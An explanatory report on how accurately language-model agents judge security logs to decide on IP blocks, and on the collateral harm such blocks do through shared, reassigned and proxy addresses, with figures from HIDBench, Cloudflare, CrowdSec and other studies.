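*HIDBench* puts nine much more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, through a demanding test on the logs of individual computers. These logs record the programs that run on a machine, the files they open and the connections they make. For each known attack, the researchers extract the logs from the period of the attack and from an equally long period on either side. A model first picks out suspicious command lines. Software then collects everything connected with those commands, and from this the model lists the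 programs, files and IP addresses it identifies as malicious. The model answers three times, and the majority answer is used.

*HIDBench* reports precision, the false positive rate and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes into one number. An MCC of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The paper leaves out recall, but one can estimate it. When nearly all events are harmless,

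MCC ≈ √(precision × recall)

and recall is therefore roughly MCC² / precision. On the dataset called E5 CADETS, Opus 4.6 had an MCC of 0.404 and a precision of 0.280. This gives a recall of 58% and a false negative rate of 42%. For the three NodLink datasets, the published figures are enough to reconstruct the exact counts. On WIN10, for example, Opus 4.6 found 21 of 136 malicious events and wrongly flagged 4 of 2,275 harmless ones.

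The table gives the results for two of the strongest models, with false negative rates calculated this way. It omits two datasets that have only three or four malicious events each.

| Dataset | Malicious share | Opus 4.6: false positives | Opus 4.6: false negatives | GPT-5.2: false positives | GPT-5.2: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 CADETS | 0.13% | 0.04% | 48% | 0.01% | 68% |
| E3 THEIA | 0.05% | 0.001% | 91% | 0.001% | 92% |
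| E5 CADETS | 0.02% | 0.074% | 42% | 0.033% | 83% |
| E5 THEIA | 0.05% | 0.013% | 93% | 0.042% | 93% |
| NodLink HW17 | 3.3% | 0.65% | 56% | 2.15% | 19% |
| NodLink HW20 | 3.5% | 0.85% | 42% | 0.51% | 60% |
| NodLink WIN10 | 5.6% | 0.18% | 85% | 0.22% | 92% |

The false positive rates are far lower than in the test with GPT-4, but malicious events are so rare that even these rates can leave precision low. On E5 CADETS, Opus 4.6 flagged fewer than one in a thousand harmless events, but 72% of the events it flagged were harmless.

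The false negative rates overstate how often models miss attacks. An attack leaves many traces, and someone who finds six malicious events out of 64 has still found the attack. Blocking the attacker, however, requires one particular trace, the attacker's address.

The data mattered at least as much as the model. Across the nine models, precision averaged about 83% on the E3 datasets and 15% on the noisier E5 datasets, according to the paper's results table (its text gives 89% and 61%). Precision also fell on E5 for two detectors without a language model, from 66% to 43% for Orthrus and from 85% to 12% for Velox, even though both had learned from attack-free logs of the same machines.

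Some models found more attacks only by flagging more harmless events. On NodLink HW17, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 14 of 16 malicious events with a false positive rate of 4.5%, while Opus 4.6 found 7 with a rate of 0.65%. Opus cost $1.81 per file on this dataset and Gemini about one cent. A developer who picks a cheap model to judge thousands of addresses a day may therefore get many more wrongful blocks.

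These results may not carry over to IP blocking. The researchers excluded bare network events, which contain little more than IP addresses and the type of traffic, from the first step because they are harder to classify. The models relied on command lines, which are not available to a network firewall. In a sample answer, Opus 4.6 correctly identified a malicious program with a random name and suggested that it had arrived through the web server. It wrote under "IPs" that the data contained none, so a blocking agent would have detected the attack but had no address to block.

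*HIDBench* divides the evidence that DeepSeek V3.2 cited into items that were openly malicious and items that the model inferred were malicious from their context. The inferred items, which included IP addresses, outnumbered the openly malicious ones in three of four attacks. The paper warns that this kind of reasoning can implicate harmless activity that happened alongside an attack. A blocker that acted on such an inference could cut off a harmless address because it appeared in the log around the time of an attack.

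Boffa's tool LogPrécis labels each command in an attacker's remote login session with its purpose, such as exploring the machine or staying on it. It reduced more than 400,000 sessions to fewer than 3,000 patterns. In data from December 2022, it identified an attack that the public reports cited in Boffa's thesis described only in April and May 2023. These results are evidence that language models can organise logs of known attacks. However, the sessions came from honeypots, decoy machines that no legitimate user has a reason to visit, so the test data contain no harmless users and provide no false positive rate.

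### Alerts from another detector

An alert includes the name of the rule that fired, and this name can mislead a model. When Bui and colleagues gave untuned models the name along with the packets, the models performed worse because they more often mistook false alarms for successful attacks. BERT had learned from examples which names usually accompany false alarms, and its average recall rose from 92% to 98% when the name was included.

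A developer might try to fix this by listing the harmless rule names in the prompt, which probably works if the list is short. But in Boffa's tests with lists of forbidden words, accuracy fell by up to 30% as the lists grew, regardless of the model's size or design. Ordinary code is safer for a list of hundreds of rule names or protected addresses because it checks every entry every time.

The Illinois alerts illustrate how misjudging false alarms lowers precision. If failed attacks count as malicious, a model with GPT-4's recall of 87% and its 60% error rate on false alarms would have a precision of about 35% on these alerts. The earlier calculation, which assumed a 1% false positive rate, gave about 97%. The rates that Canale measured for a model screening alerts would give about 70%. The two experiments used different models and different alerts, so the difference between 35% and 70% doesn't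 measure progress.

### Why test scores mislead

Many tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a real network does. If half of the web requests in the 2010 dataset were attacks, TrafficLLM's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 1.3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, its precision would be about 7% on a website where one request in 1,000 is an attack.

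Several of TrafficLLM's ten datasets are also old, dating from between 2010 and 2016, and software and attacks have changed since. Because the datasets are public, a model may have read descriptions of the attacks during training. *HIDBench* hid the dataset names and found no sign of memorised answers. It also argues that the poor scores on E5 are evidence against memorisation. That is reasonable for E5, but it doesn't rule out memorisation on E3, where scores were much better.

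Models can also learn shortcuts. Packets from one connection have closely related sequence numbers, which computers use to put the packets in order. If a connection's packets are split between the training and test data, a model can use these numbers to recognise the connection without learning anything about the kind of traffic. Boffa found that such shortcuts, including recurring domain names, raised accuracy by up to 70% and had affected papers at leading conferences. When the tests removed the shortcuts, a simple classifier with hand-picked features beat all the pretrained models on one of the datasets. TrafficLLM reads nearly everything in the packet headers, so shortcuts could partly explain its high scores.

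Mixing events from different months in a test causes a similar leak, because the model can learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on. Bui and colleagues cite a survey of machine learning in security in which 57% of studies made this mistake. Their own tests avoid it by using a cut-off date, and the drop to 73% suggests how much a mixed test can overstate performance.

The weakness of the Huawei data is its labels. The firewall's rules select the events, automatic processing assigns the severity labels, and people review only some of them. For each of the ten most common rule names, at least 98% of events have the same verdict, malicious or not, so a simple list of names and their usual verdicts would score well. BERT's 98% score with the rule names therefore largely measures agreement with the existing firewall. The data also excludes attacks that the firewall missed,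 so it can't show whether a model would catch them.

*HIDBench* has better labels, which come from the official records of the simulated attacks, but every stretch of log it uses contains an attack. Most of the logs a real blocker checks contain none. The results therefore don't measure how often a model would falsely report an attack when the prompt asks it to look for one in a log that has none.

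### Stated confidence

A confidence threshold is of little use when the model is poorly calibrated, and some agents don't produce probabilities. Baker's agent has the model rate its confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", with no error rate defined for each rating.

The experiment with GPT-4 shows a small sign of overconfidence. The model could decline to classify an event by choosing the fifth label, which the prompt described as "Other: don't know, need further information". It chose this label for 18 of the 20 events where that label was correct, but for none of the other 80, of which it mislabeled 53.

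To check calibration, a developer groups the verdicts by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of each group that was right. Even if a test of *n* confident verdicts finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% statistical confidence). The developer therefore needs about 3,000 confident verdicts with no errors to support a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong.

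Even a well-calibrated model loses its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose that half of the cases in a test are malicious, and that 95 out of 100 cases to which the model gives a 95% chance of being malicious really are. In this group, malicious cases outnumber harmless ones by 19 to 1. Now suppose the model moves to a network where there are 999 harmless addresses for each malicious one, and otherwise behaves as before. The odds for an address with the same score are

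19/1 × 1/999 = 19/999

which is a probability of about 1.9%. The model still reports 95%. A threshold therefore has to come from data with roughly the same mix of harmless and malicious cases as the network that the blocker will protect, and someone has to check it again when that mix changes.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Fail2ban always gives the same result for the same log, but a language model may not. As Somani and Cherukuri explain, the model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely word. Developers can turn the temperature down so that the model always picks the most likely word. This removes most of the variation, though a hosted model's output can still differ slightly between runs because of how servers group requests and round numbers.

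*HIDBench* comes closest to measuring the effect. With a single answer per case, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 performed little better than chance. Taking the majority of three answers made them competitive, and using five or seven added almost no further improvement. Opus 4.6 did about as well with one answer as with three. The error rates in the table above are all based on three answers, so an agent that asks GPT-5.2 only once would probably make more errors. *HIDBench* also shuffled the order of the data before the model read it, which may account for some of the variation.

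The agent that Barbieri and colleagues built blocked the same simulated attack in only 13 of 18 trials, so a single test would probably have missed its failures.

Voting helps to the extent that errors are independent. If a model is wrong with probability *p* each time, the majority of three independent answers is wrong with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

which turns an error rate of 10% into 2.8%. If the model makes the same mistake every time, three answers are no better than one and cost three times as much. A stable model like Opus 4.6 repeats its mistakes along with its correct verdicts. Asking the model to review its own answer is no reliable substitute for voting either. In *HIDBench* one form of self-review raised GPT-5.2's MCC from 0.510 to 0.675, and both forms lowered Claude's.

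The same distinction determines what happens when a system judges an address again and again. An agent that checks every ten minutes makes 144 judgements a day. Suppose its false positive rate is 0.1% and the address is harmless. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful verdict that day is

1 − 0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 13.4%

If they are identical, the model is either right all day or wrong all day, and the chance stays at 0.1%.

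Across 999,000 harmless addresses, the model produces about 144,000 wrongful verdicts a day in both cases. Independent errors are spread over about 134,000 addresses, most of which get only one, while identical errors fall on the same 999 addresses at every check. If each block lasts ten minutes, innocent users lose the same total time in both cases. If each lasts 24 hours, they lose far more time when errors are independent, because a single wrongful verdict shuts an address out for a day.

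Checking less often makes wrongful blocks less likely. Baker's agent skips an address for four hours after handling it, so it judges each address at most six times a day. At the same error rate, the daily chance of a wrongful verdict is then 0.6%. Requiring two malicious verdicts in a row before blocking cuts the daily chance from 13.4% to about 0.014% if errors are independent, but changes nothing if the model repeats the same error each time. Either way, this requirement gives a real attacker at least ten more minutes.

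A developer can find out whether a model's errors are mostly random or mostly consistent by running the same harmless cases through it many times and counting how often the verdict changes. Real errors will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. The test is also worth running on known attacks. If a model misses an attacker half the time at random, it has about a 6% chance of missing that attacker four times in a row, but frequent checks won't find attackers it misses every time.

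## How a block reaches people who did nothing wrong

A model that judged every address correctly would still block innocent people. The attacker may share the address with hundreds of the internet provider's other customers, or the provider may assign it to somebody else the next day. An address that hosts one malicious website may also host thousands of harmless ones.

The measurements of this collateral damage come from systems that don't use a language model. They also apply to a model's blocks, because a firewall rule shuts out the same people whichever program wrote it.

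### Carrier-grade NAT, step by step

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 2010s the registries that hand them out had run through their reserves. Its successor, IPv6, has plenty, but many networks still don't offer it. Internet providers made do with carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public IPv4 address. NAT stands for network address translation, and with CGNAT it happens twice:

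1. A laptop sends a packet from a private address such as 192.168.1.20, which works only inside the home.
2. The home router replaces this with the address that the provider gave the router. Under CGNAT this address isn't public either. It often comes from a range reserved for the purpose, 100.64.0.0/10, so it might be 100.64.7.9.
3. The provider's equipment replaces that with a public address, say 203.0.113.45, and a port number, say 40112. It notes in a table which customer has that port.
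4. The website replies to port 40112 at 203.0.113.45, and the provider's equipment looks up the port and passes the reply back to the right home.

Under carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), an internet provider gives several customers the same public address and assigns them different ports. A website's firewall can read both the address and the port, but the port is of little use for a lasting block because the provider will usually reassign it to another customer soon. A rule that drops all traffic from a shared address, such as 203.0.113.45, therefore shuts out the attacker and every other customer using that address. People who use a virtual private network (VPN) also share addresses, but they generally know they are using a VPN, whereas CGNAT customers didn't choose CGNAT and mostly don't know about it.

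### How much traffic comes from shared addresses

One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) used this difference in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* to find shared addresses in the logs of a large content delivery network, which serves websites from machines close to their visitors. They counted each address's requests per hour over three weekdays in July 2025 and split the counts into regular waves with a Fourier transform. They classed an address as "massively shared" if its strongest wave had a period of 24 hours and its three strongest waves together explained more than 70% of the variation.

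To find out how many customers an address must serve before the method picks it out, the team added up the traffic of addresses that serve one household each. The combined traffic met the method's criteria once it covered between 45 and 160 households, so the method picks out addresses with at least 50 to 100 customers.

Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses qualified, but they sent 41.1% of all requests. The share of addresses is less certain than the share of requests. When the team tested the method on ranges with one customer per address, up to about 2% of those addresses also qualified, so mistakes could account for much of the 1.6%. Mistakes are unlikely to account for 41.1% of requests, because single households don't send that much traffic.

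A randomly chosen address would therefore seldom be massively shared, but blocking systems don't choose at random. Baker's agent starts with the addresses whose packets the firewall dropped most often, and Fail2ban acts on those that collect enough failures, so both favour busy addresses. In 85% of countries, the busiest tenth of addresses sent more than 90% of the massively shared traffic. The problem is also growing, as massively shared addresses sent 36% of IPv4 requests in January 2024 and 45% in October 2025.

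### Cloudflare's study of CGNAT addresses

A single packet doesn't reveal whether its sender is behind CGNAT. In October 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, published a method for working it out from many requests. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, first needed examples of CGNAT addresses to train a classifier, and no complete list exists. They combined several sources:

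- More than 9,000 RIPE Atlas probes, small measuring devices on networks around the world, traced the route to their own public addresses. An address from 100.64.0.0/10 along the way pointed to CGNAT.
- Providers often give their addresses descriptive names, so the researchers searched those names for "cgnat", "cgn" and "lsn". They also searched public registration records and used customer and market reports to check that the providers really used CGNAT.
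- For comparison, they collected VPN and proxy addresses from public directories and by subscribing to VPN services.

*An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a slide deck by Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues, gives totals of 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses without large-scale sharing.

The classifier uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, rather than a language model. Its inputs include the number of requests and the variety of browsers, ports and destinations, measured for each address and for the surrounding range of 256 addresses. The researchers trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, with no range in both parts. Its accuracy was 98%, while a program that called every address unshared would have scored about 69% on the same mix of addresses. On separate data from proxies and a mobile provider,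 its accuracy was 96%. The weak point is the labelled data, which over-represents providers that name their CGNAT addresses openly or have a probe on their network.

Giotsas and Fayed then compared how websites treat CGNAT addresses and other addresses. Cloudflare scores each request for how likely it is to come from a bot, an automated program. The median share of requests it labelled as bot traffic was 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was lower for CGNAT addresses, at 7% against 13.1%, because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic. Yet websites rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as the others.

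A rate limit refuses requests from an address that exceeds a set number in a set period. Website owners who use Cloudflare set these limits. The limits probably block people who did nothing wrong because they count requests per address, and a shared CGNAT address sends 16 times as many requests as an unshared one, according to the slides.

Fail2ban's default rule, which bans an address after five failed logins in ten minutes, can block innocent users even when there is no attacker. Suppose 1,000 customers share one address and use the same server, and each mistypes a password about once a week at a random time. The server then receives an average of one failed login every ten minutes. The chance of five or more in a given ten-minute period is about 0.35%, but a day has 144 such periods, so Fail2ban has about a 40% chance of banning the address on any given day.

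Cloudflare found no bias in its bot detection, but it was assessing its own system, so an outside check would be welcome. The rate limits are milder than a block because they refuse only the excess requests. But each limit on a CGNAT address can slow hundreds of people at once, and a block on the same address would cut them all off.

### Who bears the cost

Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest allocations of IPv4 addresses decades ago. Providers elsewhere have fewer addresses for more customers and share them more widely. Hsu and colleagues found that massively shared addresses account for 54% of internet providers' IPv4 traffic in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America, 23% in Europe and 20% in Oceania. In Somalia, they make up 62% of active addresses and account for 97% of the traffic.

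Giotsas and Fayed also found far more different browsers per CGNAT address in Africa than on other continents, which suggests that each address serves more people. A block on an African address is therefore more likely to affect a shared one, and probably cuts off more people when it does. A German university whose firewall blocks a Nigerian mobile network's address may never notice that it has cut off an applicant in Lagos.

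When a block covers only a shared IPv4 address, customers who also have IPv6 can often still reach the site. About half of the providers' massively shared IPv4 traffic comes from networks with IPv6, but in Africa less than 20% does. IPv6 addresses are sometimes shared too. One large American provider sends 47% of its IPv6 traffic from massively shared ranges, each the size normally assigned to a single household or office.

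### When a block is worth making

Suppose *N* people use an address and at most one of them is an attacker. Let *p* be the probability that one of them is, *L* the loss that a block prevents in that case, and *d* the harm to each innocent person the block shuts out.

The expected benefit of a block is *pL*. If there is an attacker, the block shuts out *N* − 1 innocent people, and if there isn't, it shuts out all *N*. On average that makes

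*p*(*N* − 1) + (1 − *p*)*N* = *N* − *p*

innocent people. The block is worth making only if

*pL* > *d*(*N* − *p*)

or, solved for *p*,

*p* > *Nd* / (*L* + *d*)

If stopping the attacker is worth 100 times the harm of shutting out one innocent person (*L* = 100*d*), the threshold is *N*/101:

| People using the address | Probability of an attacker must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 50% |
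| 100 | 99% |
| 200 | no probability is high enough |

A more accurate model can bring *p* closer to 100%, but with 101 or more users, even certainty doesn't justify the block. Knowing *N* would help in those cases.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of *L* to *d*. If the attack would do 10,000 times the harm of one wrongful exclusion, as ransomware in a hospital might, a 2% probability would be enough to block an address with 200 users. The result also assumes only one attacker. If *k* users are known to be attackers and each threatens the same loss, the condition becomes *kL* > *d*(*N* − *k*). At the original ratio, two known attackers among 200 users would barely justify a block, since 200*d* exceeds 198*d*.

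The formula also assumes that a block stops the attack completely. *L* is smaller if the attacker can move to another address, for instance by using somebody's home connection.

It also assumes that everyone behind the address would have used the blocked service, which is rarely true. Suppose 1,000 people share an address and five of them would visit a small shop's website during a one-hour block. The harm is then 5*d*, and a probability above 5% is enough to justify the block. If a longer block would turn away 120 visitors without averting a greater loss, no probability would justify it, so the same evidence about the same address can justify a short block but not a long one.

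Two of the inputs are hard to get. A model's stated confidence can stand in for *p* only if it is well calibrated, and none of the evidence in Baker's prompt gives the number of people behind an address. A recent internet standard could supply *N*. Gasser, Bush and colleagues (2026), in *Publishing End-Site Prefix Lengths*, define a file in which a provider can state how many customers share a range:

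`192.0.2.0/24,24,4000`

This line means that 4,000 customers share the 256 addresses that start with 192.0.2, an average of about 16 per address. Providers choose whether to publish this information, and it is too early to tell how many will.

The firewall's owner decides whether to block and suffers the loss *L*, while strangers suffer most of the harm *d*. An owner who counts only *L* will block at almost any probability. Baker, whose home network has no visitors, in effect set *d* to zero.

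### Addresses that pass to somebody else

People can also share an address one after another, because many providers assign an address to a customer for a limited time and then give it to someone else. In a two-month study, *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) found that over 60% of the machines kept a single address. Some of the others changed addresses at regular intervals, with a median of 24 hours.

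More recent data show a similar split. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 16 months of records from 15,703 RIPE Atlas probes. About 59% of the probes never changed address, while 4% moved to a new address within the same provider's network at least once a day on average.

When a provider changes its customers' addresses often, most of a long block falls on people other than the attacker. Suppose every address changes once a day and a block starts at a random moment. The attacker keeps the address for another 12 hours on average, so half of a 24-hour block falls on the next customer, five-sixths of a 72-hour block on the next three, and 93% of a week-long block on later customers. These are three of the durations that Baker's agent suggests. A ten-minute block would reach another customer less than 1% of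 the time.

Ramanathan and colleagues monitored 151 public blocklists for 83 days and found that about 22,700 of the 2.2 million listed addresses were in ranges that change hands daily. Blocklists dropped these addresses after three days on average, faster than other addresses but still too slowly for ones that change users every day. Some stayed listed for 44 days, the whole of the longer observation period. The true number is probably much higher, because the method covers only ranges that contain a probe, mostly in Europe and North America. However, the researchers may also have counted some stable addresses, because they treated the whole range around a probe as changeable.

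The same team found 29,700 blocklisted addresses that several people were using at once. It detected this sharing through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, by contacting an address on several ports and waiting for different users to answer. It found just two users at 68.5% of these addresses, and the most it found at any address was 78. These counts are minimums because they leave out anyone sharing the address who wasn't using BitTorrent.

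Network operators know about the problem. Of the 65 the team surveyed, 85% used blocklists from outside their organisation and 59% used lists to block traffic directly. Among the 34 who answered questions about reuse, 76% thought address changes made the lists inaccurate and 56% blamed CGNAT. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), a summary by the study's lead author, notes that Cloudflare advised blocked users to get a new address by resetting their device or asking their provider. This is impossible or too expensive for some people.

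Reputation databases lag behind events, so a language model that relies on them may correctly describe what an address did last week but block whoever has it now. Baker's agent reuses database results for 24 hours, which adds as much as a day to the delay.

### Blocks on destinations, and the Austrian case

An inbound block stops outsiders from reaching a network, while an outbound block stops the network's own users from reaching an outside address, such as a server that controls infected machines. A simple rule that drops incoming packets from an address can do both, because it also drops that address's replies to the network's users unless an earlier rule lets them through.

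The harm from an outbound block depends more on how many services share the address than on how many people are behind it. Thousands of websites can share one address because the browser names the site when it connects. Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022) reports that 255 million domain names resolved to about 16 million addresses. Fewer than ten addresses accounted for 20% of the names, and 100 accounted for almost half. About 44% of the addresses had only one name in the data.

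Malicious addresses often host relatively few domains. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared five blocklists with records of which domains use which addresses. Almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain, and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. Blocking outbound traffic to a malicious address therefore usually does little collateral damage, but occasionally does a great deal.

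In late August 2022, Austrian internet providers blocked 11 IP addresses belonging to Cloudflare under a court order. Copyright holders had wanted to stop access to 14 websites, but the block also kept people in Austria from reaching thousands of unrelated sites for two days. No model or automatic detector was involved. Cloudflare had received no notice of the order and first heard of the problem from customers' complaints. The providers had recognised that the addresses were Cloudflare's, but according to TorrentFreak's *IP Address Blocking Banned After Anti-Piracy Court Order Hit Cloudflare* (2023), they had no opportunity to contest the order.

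The figure of "thousands" comes from Cloudflare, which has an interest in the matter because its business depends on putting many sites behind the same addresses. But the Austrian telecoms regulator examined the blocks and concluded in 2023 that they had violated net neutrality, the rule that providers must treat all lawful traffic alike. It would have been difficult to check beforehand which services the blocks would affect. WKO's *Netzsperren* (2023), a set of slides on the regulator's review, explains that it is technically impossible to list every service hosted on an address.

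In a much larger example, Russia was blocking 6.5 million internet resources by IP address in June 2017, and 97% of them were not the intended targets. Cloudflare cites these figures from a count by the European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit.

If a company's security agent blocked the same 11 addresses, it would cut off only the company's own staff, who could complain to their IT department. Visitors shut out by an inbound block see a failed connection and cannot tell who caused it.

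### Players, crawlers and AI agents in data centres

Ordinary people usually connect from homes, offices or phones, so many security systems treat traffic from a data centre as suspicious. But increasingly, that traffic comes from people. In cloud gaming, for example, the game runs on a machine in a data centre and the player receives only the video. The game's login service receives the data centre's address, which many players share.

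Microsoft's *Improved IP Bans* introduces a new tool for PlayFab, the company's service for running online games. It warns that banning a shared address can block players who did nothing wrong, and that the mistake can be difficult to discover and undo. Thousands of players can share a CGNAT address, and thousands or millions of cloud-streaming players can share data-centre addresses. Microsoft, which supplies the tool, gives no figures for how often wrongful bans happen. The tool makes the list of bans easier to manage, but it also lets developers ban whole ranges of addresses, so a single mistake can now affect more players.

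Companies also send their employees' web traffic through security gateways in the cloud, and some privacy services do the same for consumers. Hsu and colleagues traced between 12% and 14% of massively shared IPv4 traffic to cloud providers. Of this cloud traffic, 81% came from addresses whose requests carried identifiers for several kinds of program. These addresses probably serve people through a gateway or proxy, and blocking all data-centre addresses would shut those people out.

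The other 19% came from addresses where every sampled request carried the same program's name. These are probably bots, but many of them act in response to a person. For example, a chat application fetches a page to preview a link, and an AI assistant looks up a website to answer a question. Hsu and colleagues found that requests from one popular AI search engine followed the same smooth daily curve as a crowd of human visitors. The search engines' crawlers, which collect pages in advance, sent either a constant stream or sudden bursts. A model that judges by traffic patterns could mistake those bursts for an attack. If it blocks an AI assistant's address, the assistant can't look up the site for anyone who asks about it.

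A block on a harmless bot is a false positive if the system classified the bot as an attacker, but not if the website's owner decided to exclude it. Owners may refuse crawlers to save money or protect content. Robots.txt, the file in which owners state which pages bots may visit, may not keep every bot out, because some AI companies don't apply it to requests that a user triggered.

CircleID's *Why AI Traffic Needs Its IP Classification*, an opinion piece by a product manager at the address-leasing company IPXO, argues that websites give honest operators of AI agents a reason to disguise their traffic by routing it through home connections, because sites restrict data-centre addresses and trust home ones by default. It proposes a separate label for addresses that carry AI traffic, so that websites can set a policy for it instead of guessing. IPXO might well profit from such a label, but operators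 do have this incentive to disguise their traffic.

A reader commenting on the article raises the main objection, that anyone who wants to avoid the label can send traffic from an unlabeled address. A program's name for itself isn't proof either, since an attacker's program can use the name of a search engine's crawler. A model that reads only the log can't tell real crawlers from false ones by name, so it will either block some real ones or let some false ones in.

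## How attackers escape a block or cause one against others

Attackers can deceive a blocker by using a search crawler's name, choosing which addresses to use, deciding how much to do from each one, and writing part of the text that the model reads.

Even without any deception, an attack can get through at three points. The model may misjudge the evidence, the attacker may leave the address before the block takes effect, or the system may never carry out a correct verdict. Let *r* be the recall, *a* the share of correct verdicts that lead to a block, and *s* the share of attackers still using the address when the block takes effect. If the three are independent,

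share of attackers stopped = *r* × *a* × *s*

GreyNoise, which runs one of the databases that Baker's agent consults, estimates in *The Invisible Army* that 78% of attacking home addresses vanish before any reputation system can flag them. That would put *s* at 22% for a blocker that relies on such systems. If nine in ten correct verdicts lead to a block, the blocker would stop 19% of these attackers with 95% recall and 20% with perfect recall.

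### Too little evidence at any one address

An attacker can escape both Fail2ban and Baker's agent by working slowly or using many IP addresses. In early September 2026, someone copied pages in bulk from the online dictionaries of MindMax, a Finnish company. According to CrowdSec's *How MindMax Neutralized a Massive Bot Scraping Attack* (2026), the requests came from hundreds of thousands of home IP addresses, each of which made only one request. The account is not neutral, because it promotes the blocking tools that CrowdSec sells.

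Each of these requests, on its own, looks like a person looking up a word. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an address is malicious equal the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often malicious addresses produce that evidence than harmless ones do. If both produce it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however good the model is. The useful evidence comes from comparing addresses, such as when thousands of new visitors arrive in the same bursts, and an agent that judges one address per prompt never receives that evidence.

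To detect password guessing, a defender can count failed logins by account as well as by address. If 1,000 addresses each try one password a day on the same account, none of them reaches Fail2ban's limit, but the account has 1,000 failed logins that day. Counting by account is much less useful if the attacker tries one common password on each of many accounts. Locking an account after too many failures also locks out its owner.

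### Residential proxies and short-lived addresses

A residential proxy routes a client's traffic through other people's home connections. Whittaker (2026), in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home*, reports that the software behind these services is found in cheap streaming boxes, phone and television apps, browser extensions and pirated games. Some owners agreed to this in terms they never read, and others have routers that criminals infected. The attacked website logs the household's IP address, so blocking that address also blocks the household.

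Attackers can rent the IP addresses of infected routers cheaply. SocksEscort, a criminal service built on such routers, charged $200 a month for 5,000 proxies and advertised that they could get past spam blocklists, according to The Hacker News' *Authorities Disrupt SocksEscort Proxy Botnet Exploiting 369,000 IPs Across 163 Countries* (2026). Blocking one of these addresses deprives the attacker of a proxy that rents for four cents a month, but it also cuts the household off from the site for as long as the block lasts.

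An international police operation shut down SocksEscort, but such shutdowns may not last. CyberScoop reports that IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, was back at nearly half strength within hours of a coordinated disruption in January and later grew larger than before.

GreyNoise based its estimate on 4 billion malicious sessions over 90 days. Home connections supplied 39% of the attacking addresses. Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses* (2026) reports that most of these home addresses appeared only once or twice, and that they belonged to 683 internet providers, none of which carried more than 8% of the traffic. GreyNoise is independent of CrowdSec but also sells security data. It sees only traffic that reaches its own sensors, so an address that disappears from its records may still be attacking elsewhere.

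The same data weaken the case for blocking home addresses. Only 0.1% of sessions from home connections carried code to exploit a weakness, compared with 1% of those from hosting companies. Attackers seem to scout from home connections and then attack from rented servers, so blocking the address used for scouting may prevent few attacks.

How quickly a block must come depends on how long attackers stay. If their stays at an address average *τ* and end at random, the share still there after a delay *D* is

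*s* = e^(−*D*/*τ*)

If attackers stay at an address for ten minutes on average, 99% are still there when a block takes effect after five seconds, and 5% when it takes effect after half an hour. Baker's agent waits half an hour on average just for fresh scores. Once the attacker has moved, the block affects only the household at that address. Silent Push's *How Peer2Profit and Astroproxy Turn Your Bandwidth Into Someone Else's Product* notes that an address can be an ordinary home connection one hour and an active proxy the next, with no history that would let anyone anticipate the change.

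### The CrowdSec case

CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that a handful of the company's customers rejected just over 60,000 requests from what CrowdSec believes is a single operator copying web pages. The requests came from 51,642 addresses, fewer than 1.2 per address. These figures imply that if the customers had instead relied on a shared blocklist that added each address the instant its first request arrived, they would have stopped about 8,400 requests, or 14%, because the rest were the first from their addresses.

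Blocking whole ranges would have caught more, but it would also have blocked about 94 other addresses for each offender. The offending addresses lay in 19,084 ranges of 256 addresses, or 4.9 million addresses in total, and 89% of those ranges contained only one offender. Blocking by country would have failed too, because every offending address was in the United States, as presumably were many of the sites' real visitors.

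But CrowdSec also found 141 ranges with more than 100 offenders each. Together they held at least 14,241 of the addresses, so blocking fewer than 1% of the ranges would have covered more than a quarter of the offenders. These ranges belong to address brokers and proxy companies that pay ordinary internet providers to announce them to the rest of the internet. Many databases label the addresses residential based on the provider's name. A language model that relies on this label would probably be too cautious about blocking them. The registration record is better evidence because it names the holder.

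An earlier network was easier to block. CrowdSec's *The PaperPhone Cluster* (2026) describes 75,000 addresses in 230 address blocks, an average of 326 per block. The right response therefore depends on how the addresses are distributed, which an agent can't determine if it handles each address separately.

### Blocking the client instead of the address

CrowdSec's customers detected the bot with the company's software. Their sites sent each visitor's browser a small program, called a challenge, that reports details such as screen size, memory, number of processor cores and time zone. CrowdSec combines these details into a signature, or client fingerprint, which was identical for 63% of the addresses. For the rest, the bot varied the reported memory and processor cores, but automation software controlled the browser in every case, and browsers at 83% of the addresses reported no graphics card.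 The requests also came in the same bursts across all the American time zones, including after midnight.

A fingerprint block works on the first request from a new address and doesn't block the rest of the household. It can still block innocent people, because anyone with the same combination of settings has the same fingerprint, whatever their address. CrowdSec doesn't report how many real visitors failed its challenge, so its results don't include a false positive rate.

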